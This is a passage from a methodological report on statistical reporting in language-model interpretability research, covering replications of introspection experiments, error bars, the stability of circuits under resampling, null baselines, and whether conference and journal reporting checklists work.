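| Success | Detects the injection and names the concept | A judge model finds that the reply meets four criteria | Detection and naming scored separately, leaving out incoherent replies |
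| Result | About 20% | 0 of 400 | Llama, by layer: detection 4.3–31.7%, correct naming 0.7–12.9% |

The choice of layer may explain much of the disagreement between the two Llama studies. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at L30. This could mean layer 30 or 30% of the way through the model (about layer 38), but either is far earlier than any layer in the forum post. At L80, the model detected the injection and named the concept in only 0.7% of coherent replies. If that were the true rate in the forum experiment and every reply were coherent, the chance of seeing no successes in 400 trials would be about 6%. If only half of the replies were coherent, it would be about 25%. Layer 84 was a reasonable choice because it is two-thirds of the way through the model, where Opus did best, but the best depth may differ between models.

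The success criteria don't match either. The post says that Opus met all four of Lindsey's criteria in about 20% of trials. The criteria are that the model's report is accurate, that it depends on the internal state, that this influence doesn't pass through the model's written output, and that the model represents the state internally before describing it. Lindsey says that he doesn't demonstrate the last directly, so the 20% can't be the share of trials that met it. A single reply also can't show whether the report depends on the internal state, because that concerns what the model would have written if the state had been different.

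The percentages are also hard to compare because they count different replies. Lederman and Mahowald leave out incoherent replies, which are common with strong injections, while the forum post counts every trial. If half of the replies at L30 were incoherent, Lederman and Mahowald's 12.9% would be about 6.5% of all trials.

We can't tell how much the sampling settings contributed. With a top-p of 0.8, a model that gives "yes" a 15% chance and "no" an 85% chance always answers "no", while at temperature 1 without top-p it answers "yes" 15% of the time. If the forum author used greedy decoding, the 20 trials for each combination of settings might have been nearly identical. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gets several replies for the same injection by changing the trial number in the prompt, which produces variation even without sampling.

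The forum author names three other possible causes: the 8-bit compression, differences in the injection code and the use of only two concepts. The compression could matter, because Du and colleagues found that running a whole model in 8-bit numbers changed the calculations throughout its layers, and that their repair of the final step then had almost no effect. But they measured differences in text, not the loss of an ability, so this doesn't show that compression caused the failure.

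When the models detected an injection but named the wrong concept, their most common guess was "apple", which made up 21.3% of the Llama model's wrong answers and 74.8% of Qwen3's. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that they name the right concept only because the vector makes them more likely to talk about it. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen3 named the right concept far less often. Anyone replicating this therefore has to report whether the injection continues while the model writes.

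They also asked Qwen3 whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At many layers it answered yes as often as it did about itself, which suggests that the vector made it more likely to answer yes to this type of question. At some layers the effect was larger for questions about itself, and they used those layers for their later experiments.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) lists two more positive results on open models. One team replicated the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with suitable prompting. Another trained a model of the same size to detect steering, and it reached 95.5% with no false alarms. The second result is weak evidence about whether the ability arises without special training, because the training may have created it. But the first result, together with the results on Llama, makes it unlikely that only Anthropic's models can detect the injection and sometimes name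 the concept.

The forum post is still useful evidence that the effect is hard to find in Llama at the depth where it was strongest in Claude. Its author also released the code and every scored reply. Without access to a 405-billion-parameter model, another team could classify those 400 replies with the rules Lederman and Mahowald used, which would show how many were coherent and how many reported an injection without naming the concept. The next step would be to run the author's code at an earlier layer with all 50 of Lindsey's concepts at temperature 1.

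## Reporting variation, search and failed attempts

A result such as the 20% success rate in Lindsey's introspection experiments would probably have been a little different with other concepts, another random seed or another layer. An error bar usually covers only one of these sources of variation, so authors have to state which one. According to a checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), they should also explain how they calculated the bar and whether it shows a standard deviation (how much single results differ) or a standard error (how uncertain their average is).

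| Source of variation | How to measure it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | Calculate a standard error across prompts, or resample them | Number of prompts, any groups of related prompts, and the interval |
| Randomness in training or generation | Train or generate again with other seeds | Number of seeds, and the result for each |
| The researcher's choices of method | Repeat the analysis with other reasonable methods | The alternatives tried, and the range of results |

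Running ten seeds on the same 50 prompts can't show whether another 50 prompts would give the same result. Choices of method, such as which ablation to use, are not random draws, so they have no standard error. The IOI circuit's score ranged from below zero to above 100% under different ablations, and the average of those scores would mean very little.

### Error bars for a success rate

If a model succeeds in 10 of 50 independent trials, its success rate p is 20%, and the standard error is:

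SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) = 0.057

The result is therefore 20% plus or minus 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 9% to 31%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error in brackets under every score, along with the number of questions. (This is Evan Miller of Anthropic, not the Miller who retested the IOI circuit.)

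The formula works badly near 0% and 100%. For one success in 50 trials, it gives an interval from −2% to 6%. For zero successes in 400 trials, as in the forum experiment on introspection, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. Intervals designed for small counts avoid both problems.

The formula also assumes the trials are independent. Suppose researchers generate ten replies to each of 50 prompts. Treating these as 500 trials reduces the standard error to 1.8 points, but if the ten replies to a prompt always agree, the correct figure is still 5.7 points. Researchers can average the replies to each prompt and then calculate the standard error from the 50 averages.

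Related prompts cause the same problem. In Miller's example, MGSM, each of 250 maths questions appears in ten languages. Accounting for these groups raised one model's standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, and tripled it on a reading test with several questions per passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small, which means the correct ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. In interpretability, prompts often group naturally by template, so a thousand prompts from 15 templates may be much weaker evidence than a thousand unrelated sentences.

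Comparisons on the same prompts can be more precise than the separate error bars suggest. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 200 prompts without steering and 100 with it. If we treat the two rates as independent samples, the 10-point increase has a standard error of 4.9 points. But if steering makes the model refuse 24 prompts it previously answered and answer 4 it previously refused, the standard error calculated from the prompt-by-prompt differences is only 2.6 points. Readers can't calculate this from the two rates, so the paper should report it.

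Sampling during generation also adds noise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two sampled runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running the unsteered model twice shows how large this noise is.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variance that sampling adds to scores. On a true-or-false test where the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, one sampled reply per question gives scores with a variance of 1/4. Greedy decoding also gives 1/4, because it turns every probability into 0 or 1. Averaging four sampled replies per question would halve the variance, while extra greedy replies wouldn't reduce it.

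### Measuring how much a circuit changes

Researchers can measure how much a circuit varies by repeating the search and checking how much the resulting circuits overlap, since a set of components and connections (edges) has no average to put an error bar on. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 12, the index is 12 ÷ (20 + 20 − 12) = 12/28, or 0.43.

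Collecting many new datasets takes a lot of resources, so researchers imitate it with bootstrap resampling. From a list of 1,000 prompts, they draw 1,000 at random with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. They run the whole search on the new list and repeat the process, say, 100 times. A lower mean Jaccard index over all pairs of resulting circuits indicates that the circuit depends more on the particular prompts.

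The overlap index doesn't measure whether two circuits do the same job. Rai and colleagues found circuits for two variants of the entity-binding task, with an overlap of 0.46 among their top edges. On the second variant, the first circuit had a faithfulness of 39%, compared with 93% for that variant's own circuit. On the first variant, the second circuit had a faithfulness of 96%, compared with 108% for that variant's own circuit. The overlap is the same in both directions, but the second circuit transferred far better than the first.

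### Circuits under resampling

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this kind of stability in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement (SVA), and greater-than, where the model completes a phrase such as "from 1732 to 17" with a later year. They found circuits with edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge without running each patch.

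The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 with 100 bootstrap resamples and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the results behind these averages. "Disagreement" is the share of inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Disagreement, bootstrap | Overlap, paraphrase | Disagreement, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 21% | 0.64 | 22% |
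| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 0.85 | 17% |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 66% | 0.88 | 16% |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.74 | 18% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% | 0.89 | 1% |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 80% | – | – |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | – | – |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% | – | – |

The two averages cover different experiments, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the SVA prompts. Without SVA, the bootstrap average falls to 0.43, which widens the gap. But the IOI rows for the Llama models compare circuits of very different quality. The greater-than rows are a fairer comparison, since disagreement is similar in both conditions. Overlap in those rows is still much lower under bootstrap resampling.

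When Méloux and colleagues ran the search on fixed data for Llama Instruct, the circuits disagreed with the model on 20%, 69% and 75% of inputs in the three tasks, almost the same rates as after resampling. The IOI and SVA circuits were therefore poor even without resampling. These results don't support the paper's conclusion, drawn from the high disagreement under resampling, that the circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. They also weaken the claim that circuits are less stable in larger models, because on IOI the larger models had the worse circuits.

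Next, they kept the data fixed and changed the method, comparing seven variants for Llama Instruct with a median circuit for each task. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on greater-than and 0.071 on IOI. Given the circuits' sizes, the greater-than figure means that a 10-edge circuit shared three edges with a 28-edge one. The highest possible index for circuits of those sizes is 0.36, when all ten edges match. The IOI figure means that a nine-edge circuit and a six-edge circuit shared one edge.

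The seven IOI circuits have only 3 to 12 edges and disagree with the full model on 69–82% of inputs. Five of the seven variants replaced activations in the same way, and their circuits all disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs despite having different edges. On greater-than, the same five variants produced circuits of 10 to 23 edges, which all disagreed on 20% of inputs. These identical scores may mean that the chosen edges had almost no influence on the output. Scoring an empty circuit would test this. If so, the low overlap between circuits is evidence of a failed search rather than of several competing mechanisms.

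The result for IOI in GPT-2 small is more convincing because those circuits agreed with the model on 89% of inputs but had an overlap of only 0.67.

Some of the instability may be confined to the less important edges. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once and found 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and seven appeared in over 80% of them. Readers would learn more from a list of how often each edge appears than from a single mean overlap.

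They also measured exact patching effects and found that an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 1,000 independent prompts gives a standard error of about 3% of the mean. A strong edge should still make the cutoff despite this much noise, but an edge just above it may not, because many others have similar scores.

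Méloux and colleagues caution that they tested only the EAP family on three simple tasks, and could compute exact effects only for GPT-2 small on two of them. They note that their index gives every edge equal weight, so it could hide a stable core. They also say that instability doesn't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, because some of it may come from small samples or approximation errors. Later work by Wu and colleagues on how circuits vary with prompt templates suggests that better estimates help reduce instability. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits found with their new scoring method overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, with similar faithfulness.

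### Is 0.8 a good threshold?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of their eight combinations of task and model passes, SVA in GPT-2 small, with a score of 1.00. But in seven of the eight settings tried for that combination, the circuit had only one edge. The Jaccard index of two one-edge circuits can only be 0 or 1, so this pass is not very informative.

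A fixed threshold treats circuits of different sizes unequally. Two 20-edge circuits pass if they share 18 edges (18/22 = 0.82), but two seven-edge circuits fail if they share six (6/8 = 0.75). Very large circuits can pass by chance, since two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges would have an index of about 0.82.

A stable circuit can also be incomplete. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a system with two parts that can each produce the output alone. A search that always breaks ties in favour of the same part would return the same circuit every time and never report the other part.

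The threshold is therefore more useful for prompting discussion than for deciding what to publish. An overlap of 0.67 is easier to interpret when the paper also reports the circuit's size, its faithfulness, and the overlap expected between random circuits of that size.

### Reporting the search

Researchers usually try many layers, heads, steering strengths and thresholds before choosing the ones they report. If they test each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B at the 5% level and no layer has any effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%, assuming the tests are independent. Results from neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, which usually lowers this figure, but it stays well above 5%.

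The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 32 tests would have to be significant at the 0.16% level. Readers can apply the correction themselves only if the paper reports how many tests the researchers ran, including those they abandoned.

Searching also inflates the size of the reported effect when researchers pick components using the same prompts they test them on. If the true success rate is 20% at all 32 layers and each layer gets 50 independent trials, the best layer will score about 32% on average. A stricter significance level doesn't correct this, so researchers need to retest the chosen layer on other prompts.

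A paper can describe its search in two or three sentences, as in this invented example: "We tried 32 layers and five strengths (160 settings) on 100 development prompts and chose the setting with the highest judge score. We then tested it once on 200 new prompts. We release the results for all 160 settings." If the researchers also tried other metrics or changed the cutoff for incoherent replies, they should say so, because each change gave them another chance to find a good result.

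Researchers can also preregister a study by publishing the planned analysis before they see the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this among the reforms that psychology and the social sciences adopted after their replication crisis. Preregistration suits a final test better than early exploration, when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

### Dead salmon and null baselines

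In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the mistake using a BERT model with random weights. It correlates the model's activations on 300 film-review sentences with whether each was positive or negative. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level, though according to the paper they probably wouldn't survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

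A correction is not enough when the effect is real but unrelated to what the model learned. The paper trained probes to predict sentiment from the trained BERT, and they did better than chance at every layer. It then trained the same probes on 100 copies of the model with fresh random weights. No layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Layers with random weights still pass on information about the input words, which a probe can use, much as happens with the SAEs trained on random models.

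Only in the middle layers did the probes predict parts of speech significantly better from the trained model than from the random copies. The probes give no clear evidence that training added part-of-speech information to the other layers, though those layers may still contain it.

The choice of what to randomise matters too. In a test on Pythia-160M, the probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, so a comparison with guessing would have attributed to the later layers information that was already in their input. The final layers of the trained model still clearly outperformed the randomised versions.

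The paper calculates its p-values as follows:

p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random models)

With 20 random models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper notes that this is enough for the 5% level, but that holds only for a single test. A Bonferroni correction for testing all 12 layers of BERT-base lowers the threshold to 0.0042. With 100 random models, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0099, and researchers would need at least 239 to reach the threshold. They could use fewer by comparing the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each random model, so that both go through the same search.

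A natural baseline for a circuit is a set of random circuits in the same model. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with 100 random ones at each of several sizes. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so its faithfulness is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it failed all three of their stricter tests, and they could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect on its faithfulness.

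In one of their stricter tests, Shi and colleagues looked for unnecessary edges and applied a Bonferroni correction. A circuit passes if the test finds none, so both the correction and a small sample make passing easier. The team acknowledges that they did not study how often their other two strict tests would miss a real fault. Researchers who report a "pass" should say whether they found evidence for the circuit or only failed to find evidence against it.

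Many null baselines don't require retraining, which weakens the main practical objection to them, that they take too much compute. Researchers can shuffle the labels, randomly rotate the activations or randomise a single block. Beating such a baseline is still a minimal test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. It can show that a finding depends on something the model learned, but not that the explanation is right.

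### Chosen examples and negative results

If a steering vector works on 10% of prompts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 99.5%. One impressive example is therefore almost no evidence that the method is reliable. It can still show readers what success looks like, but the paper should label it as hand-picked and print some randomly drawn examples next to it. At a 10% success rate, 20 random examples would include about two successes and 18 failures.

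A single example can also make a good method look bad. Wu and colleagues plotted one SVA prompt, sample 78. Its unfaithfulness, the distance of the faithfulness score from its ideal value of 1, was 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit but rose to around 80 with a larger one. The cause is division by a number close to zero, as with the extreme scores of the IOI circuit on single prompts. They also plotted the other prompts from the same template, and most had low unfaithfulness.

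They also report a negative result. They had hoped that models trained to have mostly zero weights would use one circuit for every template of a task. The overlap between templates did rise as the models became sparser, which could easily have been mistaken for success. But the overlap between circuits for different *tasks* rose too, in one case by a comparable amount, so the sparser models may simply have reused the same parts for everything. Both the result and the comparison between tasks that exposed the problem are useful to any team considering the same remedy.

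A negative result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. Suppose steering changes the refusal rate by 1 point, with a paired standard error of 2.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to 6 points, so the researchers can report that they found no increase larger than about 6 points, but not that steering has no effect. In an equivalence test, they decide in advance how small a change counts as negligible, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses tests of this kind. The method it adapts also included positive controls, conditions where an effect is known to exist. If an experiment fails to detect the effect in those conditions, its negative results elsewhere are weak evidence that an effect is absent.

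The failed attempt to find introspection in Llama had a partial control of this kind. When the injection was strong, the model named the injected concept, so the vector clearly affected its output.

The most useful failed attempts to report are those that limit the main claim or that another team would probably repeat. A run that crashed because of a bug is rarely of interest. One sentence per failure is often enough, as in this invented example: "The same vector at layers 5 to 10 changed refusals by 1 point on average (95% interval −4 to 6, 200 prompts)."

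## Checklists and whether they work

Large machine-learning conferences already ask authors about data, experimental settings and error bars, often through a checklist they fill in at submission. The questions have to suit every kind of machine-learning study, so an interpretability paper can satisfy them without mentioning some of the choices that determine its results.

### What the conferences ask for

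NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist of 16 questions, answering each with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justifying the answer in a sentence or two. Papers that lack the checklist are rejected before review, and the answers are published with accepted papers. A "no" is usually acceptable if the authors give a good reason, such as that computing error bars would take too much compute, but NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view a "no" to the reproducibility question unfavorably.

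It is less clear how much the answers count. The paper template tells authors that reviewers will be asked to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but the NeurIPS (2026) handbook only invites them to use it as a tool.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has a similar checklist, last updated for its October 2024 cycle. Authors who answer "yes" must name the section that contains the information. The system rejects papers without review if they systematically lack both section numbers and justifications. The table compares the questions that matter most for interpretability.

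| Subject | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Does the paper "specify all the training and test details" needed to understand the results? | "Did you discuss the experimental setup, including hyperparameter search and best-found hyperparameter values?" |
| Data | Does the paper "provide open access to the data and code", with instructions? | Did you report "relevant statistics like the number of examples" and the data splits? |
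| Statistics | Does the paper "report error bars suitably and correctly defined", or other information about significance? | Did you report descriptive statistics, and is it clear "whether you are reporting the max, mean, etc. or just a single run"? |
| Software | Does the paper credit existing code, data and models and state their licences? (The guidelines also ask for versions.) | For existing packages, did you report "the implementation, model, and parameter settings used"? |

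ACL Rolling Review also asks authors to report the results of their hyperparameter searches, including runs they stopped early or that did not give the best result. If researchers count the layer and steering strength as hyperparameters, this covers much of the search behind a steering result. NeurIPS asks whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. The answer can reveal a search, but not what the researchers tried.

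ICLR and ICML, two other large conferences, rely more on encouragement. ICLR strongly encourages a paragraph on reproducibility but requires a section on the authors' use of AI. Under ICLR's 2026 rules, the reproducibility paragraph was optional and did not count toward the page limit. ICML encourages authors to submit code in 2026 and considers reproducibility and code availability when it selects papers.

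### A patching study that passes

Suppose researchers want to know how GPT-2 small chooses between "is" and "are". They "patch out" each attention head on 400 prompts with singular subjects, and call a head important if the logit difference ("is" minus "are") falls by at least 0.5. They never state in their paper what replaces the head's output. They could answer the four NeurIPS questions on reproducibility as follows.

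| Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| 4. Information needed to reproduce the results | Yes. Section 3 gives the model, prompt templates, patching procedure and metric. |
| 5. Open data and code | No. We will release both on publication. |
| 6. Experimental settings | Yes. Section 3 gives the number of prompts and the cutoff of 0.5, which we chose on separate prompts. |
| 7. Error bars | Yes. We report standard errors across the 400 prompts and give the formula. |

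All four answers look truthful, and the "no" is allowed because NeurIPS doesn't reject papers just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. But the missing value can change which heads the paper identifies as important. Suppose one head favours "is" whatever the subject, adding 1.5 to the logit difference on singular prompts and 0.9 on plural ones. The table counts only this direct contribution.

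| What replaces the head's output | Contribution after patching | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 1.5 |
| Its output on a plural prompt | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Its mean output over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The head is important with the first two replacements but not with the third. The error bars across prompts give no hint of this.

Question 4 covers any information that affects the main claims, so on a strict reading the answer should be "no". But the question does little to remind authors who don't realise that the replacement value matters. They will answer "yes" in good faith, and reviewers who don't realise it either will accept the answer. Authors who do realise it would probably have reported the value without a checklist.

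The ACL Rolling Review question about packages comes closer to covering the replacement value, which would be among the settings if the team used a library's patching function. However, its examples are text-processing tools and ROUGE, a score for comparing texts, and a team that wrote its own patching code could reasonably skip the question.

A more specific question, such as "What replaced each ablated activation, and which inputs did it come from?", would solve the problem because nobody can answer it with "yes". Similar questions could cover the rule for pairing clean and corrupted prompts, the decoding settings and the order of averaging.

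NeurIPS also leaves a gap on assumptions, requiring a full set of them only for theoretical results. For experiments, it asks authors to discuss strong assumptions in the limitations, which is much less than Lin and Liu's five-part rule for causal claims requires.

### Evidence from machine learning

Pineau and colleagues describe the reproducibility programme at NeurIPS 2019, which combined a checklist, a policy encouraging authors to release code and a challenge in which other teams tried to reproduce papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. Because the organisers introduced the checklist and the code policy together, without a control group, nobody can say how much of the rise the checklist caused. The linked code also may not reproduce a paper's result.

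Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the paper. Authors marked the question about error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, which seems high for a conference where most papers report experiments. NeurIPS (2021) still took some of the wording of its new checklist directly from the earlier one.

Language-processing conferences adopted their own version. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* includes items on source code, computing infrastructure, running time and the number of parameters. In *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analysed 10,405 responses to the language-processing checklist. They found signs that authors reported more about hyperparameters, validation results and summary statistics after it was introduced. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted.

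Only 46% of submissions claimed to release their code. Reviewers rated these papers 8% higher for reproducibility than the others, the largest difference for any question. But careful authors may be more likely to release code and to write clear papers, so the checklist may not have caused the difference. The data are also mostly authors' descriptions of their own papers, so we can't tell from them how many "yes" answers were accurate.

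### Evidence from biomedical journals

Biomedical researchers have checked published papers against checklists more directly. The National Academies' *Checklists and Guidelines* (2020), a record of a workshop session, describes how the neurologist Malcolm Macleod and his colleagues looked for four basic items in more than 1,000 papers on animal research from five leading British institutions. Fewer than 20% reported blinding (keeping researchers unaware of which animals had received the treatment), 15% reported randomisation, 10% reported rules for including or excluding animals, and 2% reported how the team chose the sample size. One paper reported all four, and 68% reported none.

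These omissions matter because they can accompany inflated results. Macleod described NXY-059, a drug that protected animals' brains but failed in a large clinical trial. Most of the animal studies didn't report randomisation or blinding, and the few that used both found a smaller benefit.

From 2013, the Nature journals required life sciences authors to complete a checklist, which editors then checked. In a before-and-after study that also included similar papers from other journals, reporting of all four items rose substantially. This is stronger evidence than anything available from NeurIPS, but only about 16% of the Nature papers met all the criteria after the change, up from none. Macleod concluded that a checklist alone is not enough. Sowmya Swaminathan, then head of editorial policy at Nature Research, said that checklists must be mandatory and journals must monitor compliance.

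Results for CONSORT, a reporting standard for clinical trials, are similar. One item is allocation concealment, which means preventing the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment comes next. In journals that endorsed CONSORT, 45% of trials reported this adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. The endorsing journals may have been more careful anyway, and more than half of their trials still didn't report it adequately. Shai Silberberg, of the US National Institutes of Health, partly blamed CONSORT's length, at 38 items. He suggested starting with a few crucial items and adding more after researchers have adopted them.

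Checking manuscripts against a checklist also takes time. In a pilot of MDAR, a general life-science checklist, editors at 13 journals spent an average of 24 minutes on each of 289 manuscripts, or about 116 hours in total. Only 15 of the 42 items were relevant to more than half of the manuscripts. Two people independently assessed 89 manuscripts, and on some items they agreed about relevance little more often than chance. They also sometimes disagreed about whether a manuscript had met an item that both considered relevant. Most authors and editors still called the checklist helpful, but that is weaker evidence that it works than an improvement in the papers would be.

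For interpretability papers, these results favour a short list of specific questions, with someone checking the answers. "Did you describe the ablation?" can lead to the same disagreements as the vague items in the pilot, but two readers should usually agree on whether a paper names the ablation's replacement value.

### The microarray standard

Genetics offers a closer precedent, because its results also depend on long chains of data processing. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a sample at once. In 2001, Brazma and colleagues proposed a standard called MIAME, for "minimum information about a microarray experiment". It covers six kinds of information:

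- the design of the whole experiment;
- the array, including which gene each spot measures;
- the samples and how researchers prepared them;
- the procedure for applying the samples to the array;
- the measurements, from the original images to the processed data;
- the controls and methods used for normalisation, which makes measurements from different arrays comparable.

The Nature journals began to enforce the standard in December 2002. Authors had to supply the required information, deposit their data in a public database, and include the accession number in the paper. An accession number is easier to check than a "yes" on a form because an editor can look it up, though a valid number doesn't guarantee that the files are complete.

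*Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis et al., 2009) tested how well this worked for 18 papers published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. Two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each paper. They reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies, but could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data were unavailable. Most of the discrepancies came from incomplete descriptions of the data and how they were processed.

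The sample is small and isn't compared with papers from before the rule, so it can't show whether the rule helped. But it shows that most results can still be impossible to reproduce fully when a leading journal makes a standard mandatory. In interpretability, the equivalent of the missing data would be a repository that contains the code but not the prompts or activations used for the ablation. An editor could catch this by running a script that must reproduce one number in the paper.

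### A proposal for revisable guidelines

Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as a precedent for effective standards, which is more optimistic than the audit supports. They propose a public platform where researchers review work continuously, before and after publication, and gradually turn useful lessons into guidelines. Unlike MIAME, this approach doesn't start with a committee writing a fixed standard.

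The platform would collect results that don't fit into a paper, such as failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments. Lan and colleagues give the example of a forum comment about the IOI circuit, which someone reading only the paper would miss. A researcher had retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. The test recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, a less favourable result than the original faithfulness score suggested.

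A guideline would start as a proposal backed by evidence, for example a proposal that circuit studies should run a certain test. Other researchers could challenge it, perhaps because a later experiment exposed a flaw in the test. Professional auditors could then consult the debate when choosing their own standards. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimum requirements and remain open to revision. They also suggest software that traces which evidence each claim depends on. Language models would do some of the checking, and people would verify their output.

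The paper's appendix contains sample guidelines, including these items that authors could report:

| Subject | What authors would report or release |
|---|---|
| Experiment | "Intervention operators, ablation knobs, thresholds, datasets, and code used to run the tests", in a format that lets an auditor recompute the statistics |
| Model | Fixed versions of the published weights, with hyperparameters, training logs, seeds and architecture |
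| Data | Where the data came from, and any way that test data could have influenced training, tuning or prompt design |
| Sanity checks | Results with randomised labels or weights, negative controls and counterexamples |
| Known mechanisms | Whether the method finds the right answer in models whose mechanism is known, such as the 86 partly synthetic transformers in the InterpBench benchmark |

The first item would catch the invented patching study if authors understand "ablation knobs" to include the replacement value. Listing Miller and colleagues' six choices would make the item clearer. "Replication" and "reproduction" also need defining, because Lan and colleagues use the first for repeating the same study and the second for varying its conditions, the reverse of the more common usage.

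Other items in the appendix go well beyond reporting. One would require every confirmed claim to pass tests, on inputs unlike the original ones, of whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the effect is specific to that behaviour and whether the circuit is minimal. The IOI circuit would probably fail on minimality, since Shi and colleagues found unnecessary edges in it. This rule would be hard to reconcile with the aim of setting only minimum requirements, because authors can always report which value they used for an ablation but can't ensure that their circuit passes a test.

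Lan and colleagues illustrate how an audit might work with an imagined study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. The auditors collect the weights, code and prompts, rerun some of the experiments and get similar results. They then find that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one.

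The two metrics can disagree. In an invented example, patching a component raises the probability of "urgent", the correct label, from 0.30 to 0.45 and that of "non urgent" from 0.20 to 0.40. The logit difference nevertheless falls from ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41 to ln(0.45 ÷ 0.40) = 0.12. The component makes the model more likely to give one of the two labels, but weakens its preference for the correct one. The auditors could find such a disagreement only because they had the artefacts.

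The example and the platform are hypothetical. Lan and colleagues say they hope to test the idea through surveys and workshops. They leave open who would govern the guidelines, how anyone would enforce them and how auditors could cope with the largest models.

### Objections to standards

Some researchers think it is too early for standards, because the field still disagrees about what counts as a good experiment and its methods change quickly. Lan and colleagues reply that drafting guidelines now would bring these disagreements into the open, and that activation patching, steering and circuit discovery are likely to last. This is a stronger argument for requiring disclosure than for requiring particular tests. A rule requiring every study to use mean ablation could soon look wrong, but it will still be useful to know which ablation a study used even if researchers later prefer another.

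Some also worry that standards would restrict research or discourage unusual methods. Lan and colleagues answer that each guideline should have a logical and empirical justification, and that the community should remove any that turn out to be arbitrary. Conferences already have a simpler safeguard. They let authors answer "no" and explain why, so researchers using a new kind of intervention could describe it in their own terms. The burden on authors is a better reason for caution, particularly if each conference adds its own list.

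Standards may also lead to box-ticking, as Lin and Liu partly concede about their own rule. The microarray audit supports this objection, since papers could formally meet a journal's rule and still lack usable data. Questions that require a value or a file instead of a "yes" would help. Spot checks would also help, and they are easier when the answers are public. The ACL's website, for example, posts Lan and colleagues' completed checklist next to their paper, so any reader can compare the two.

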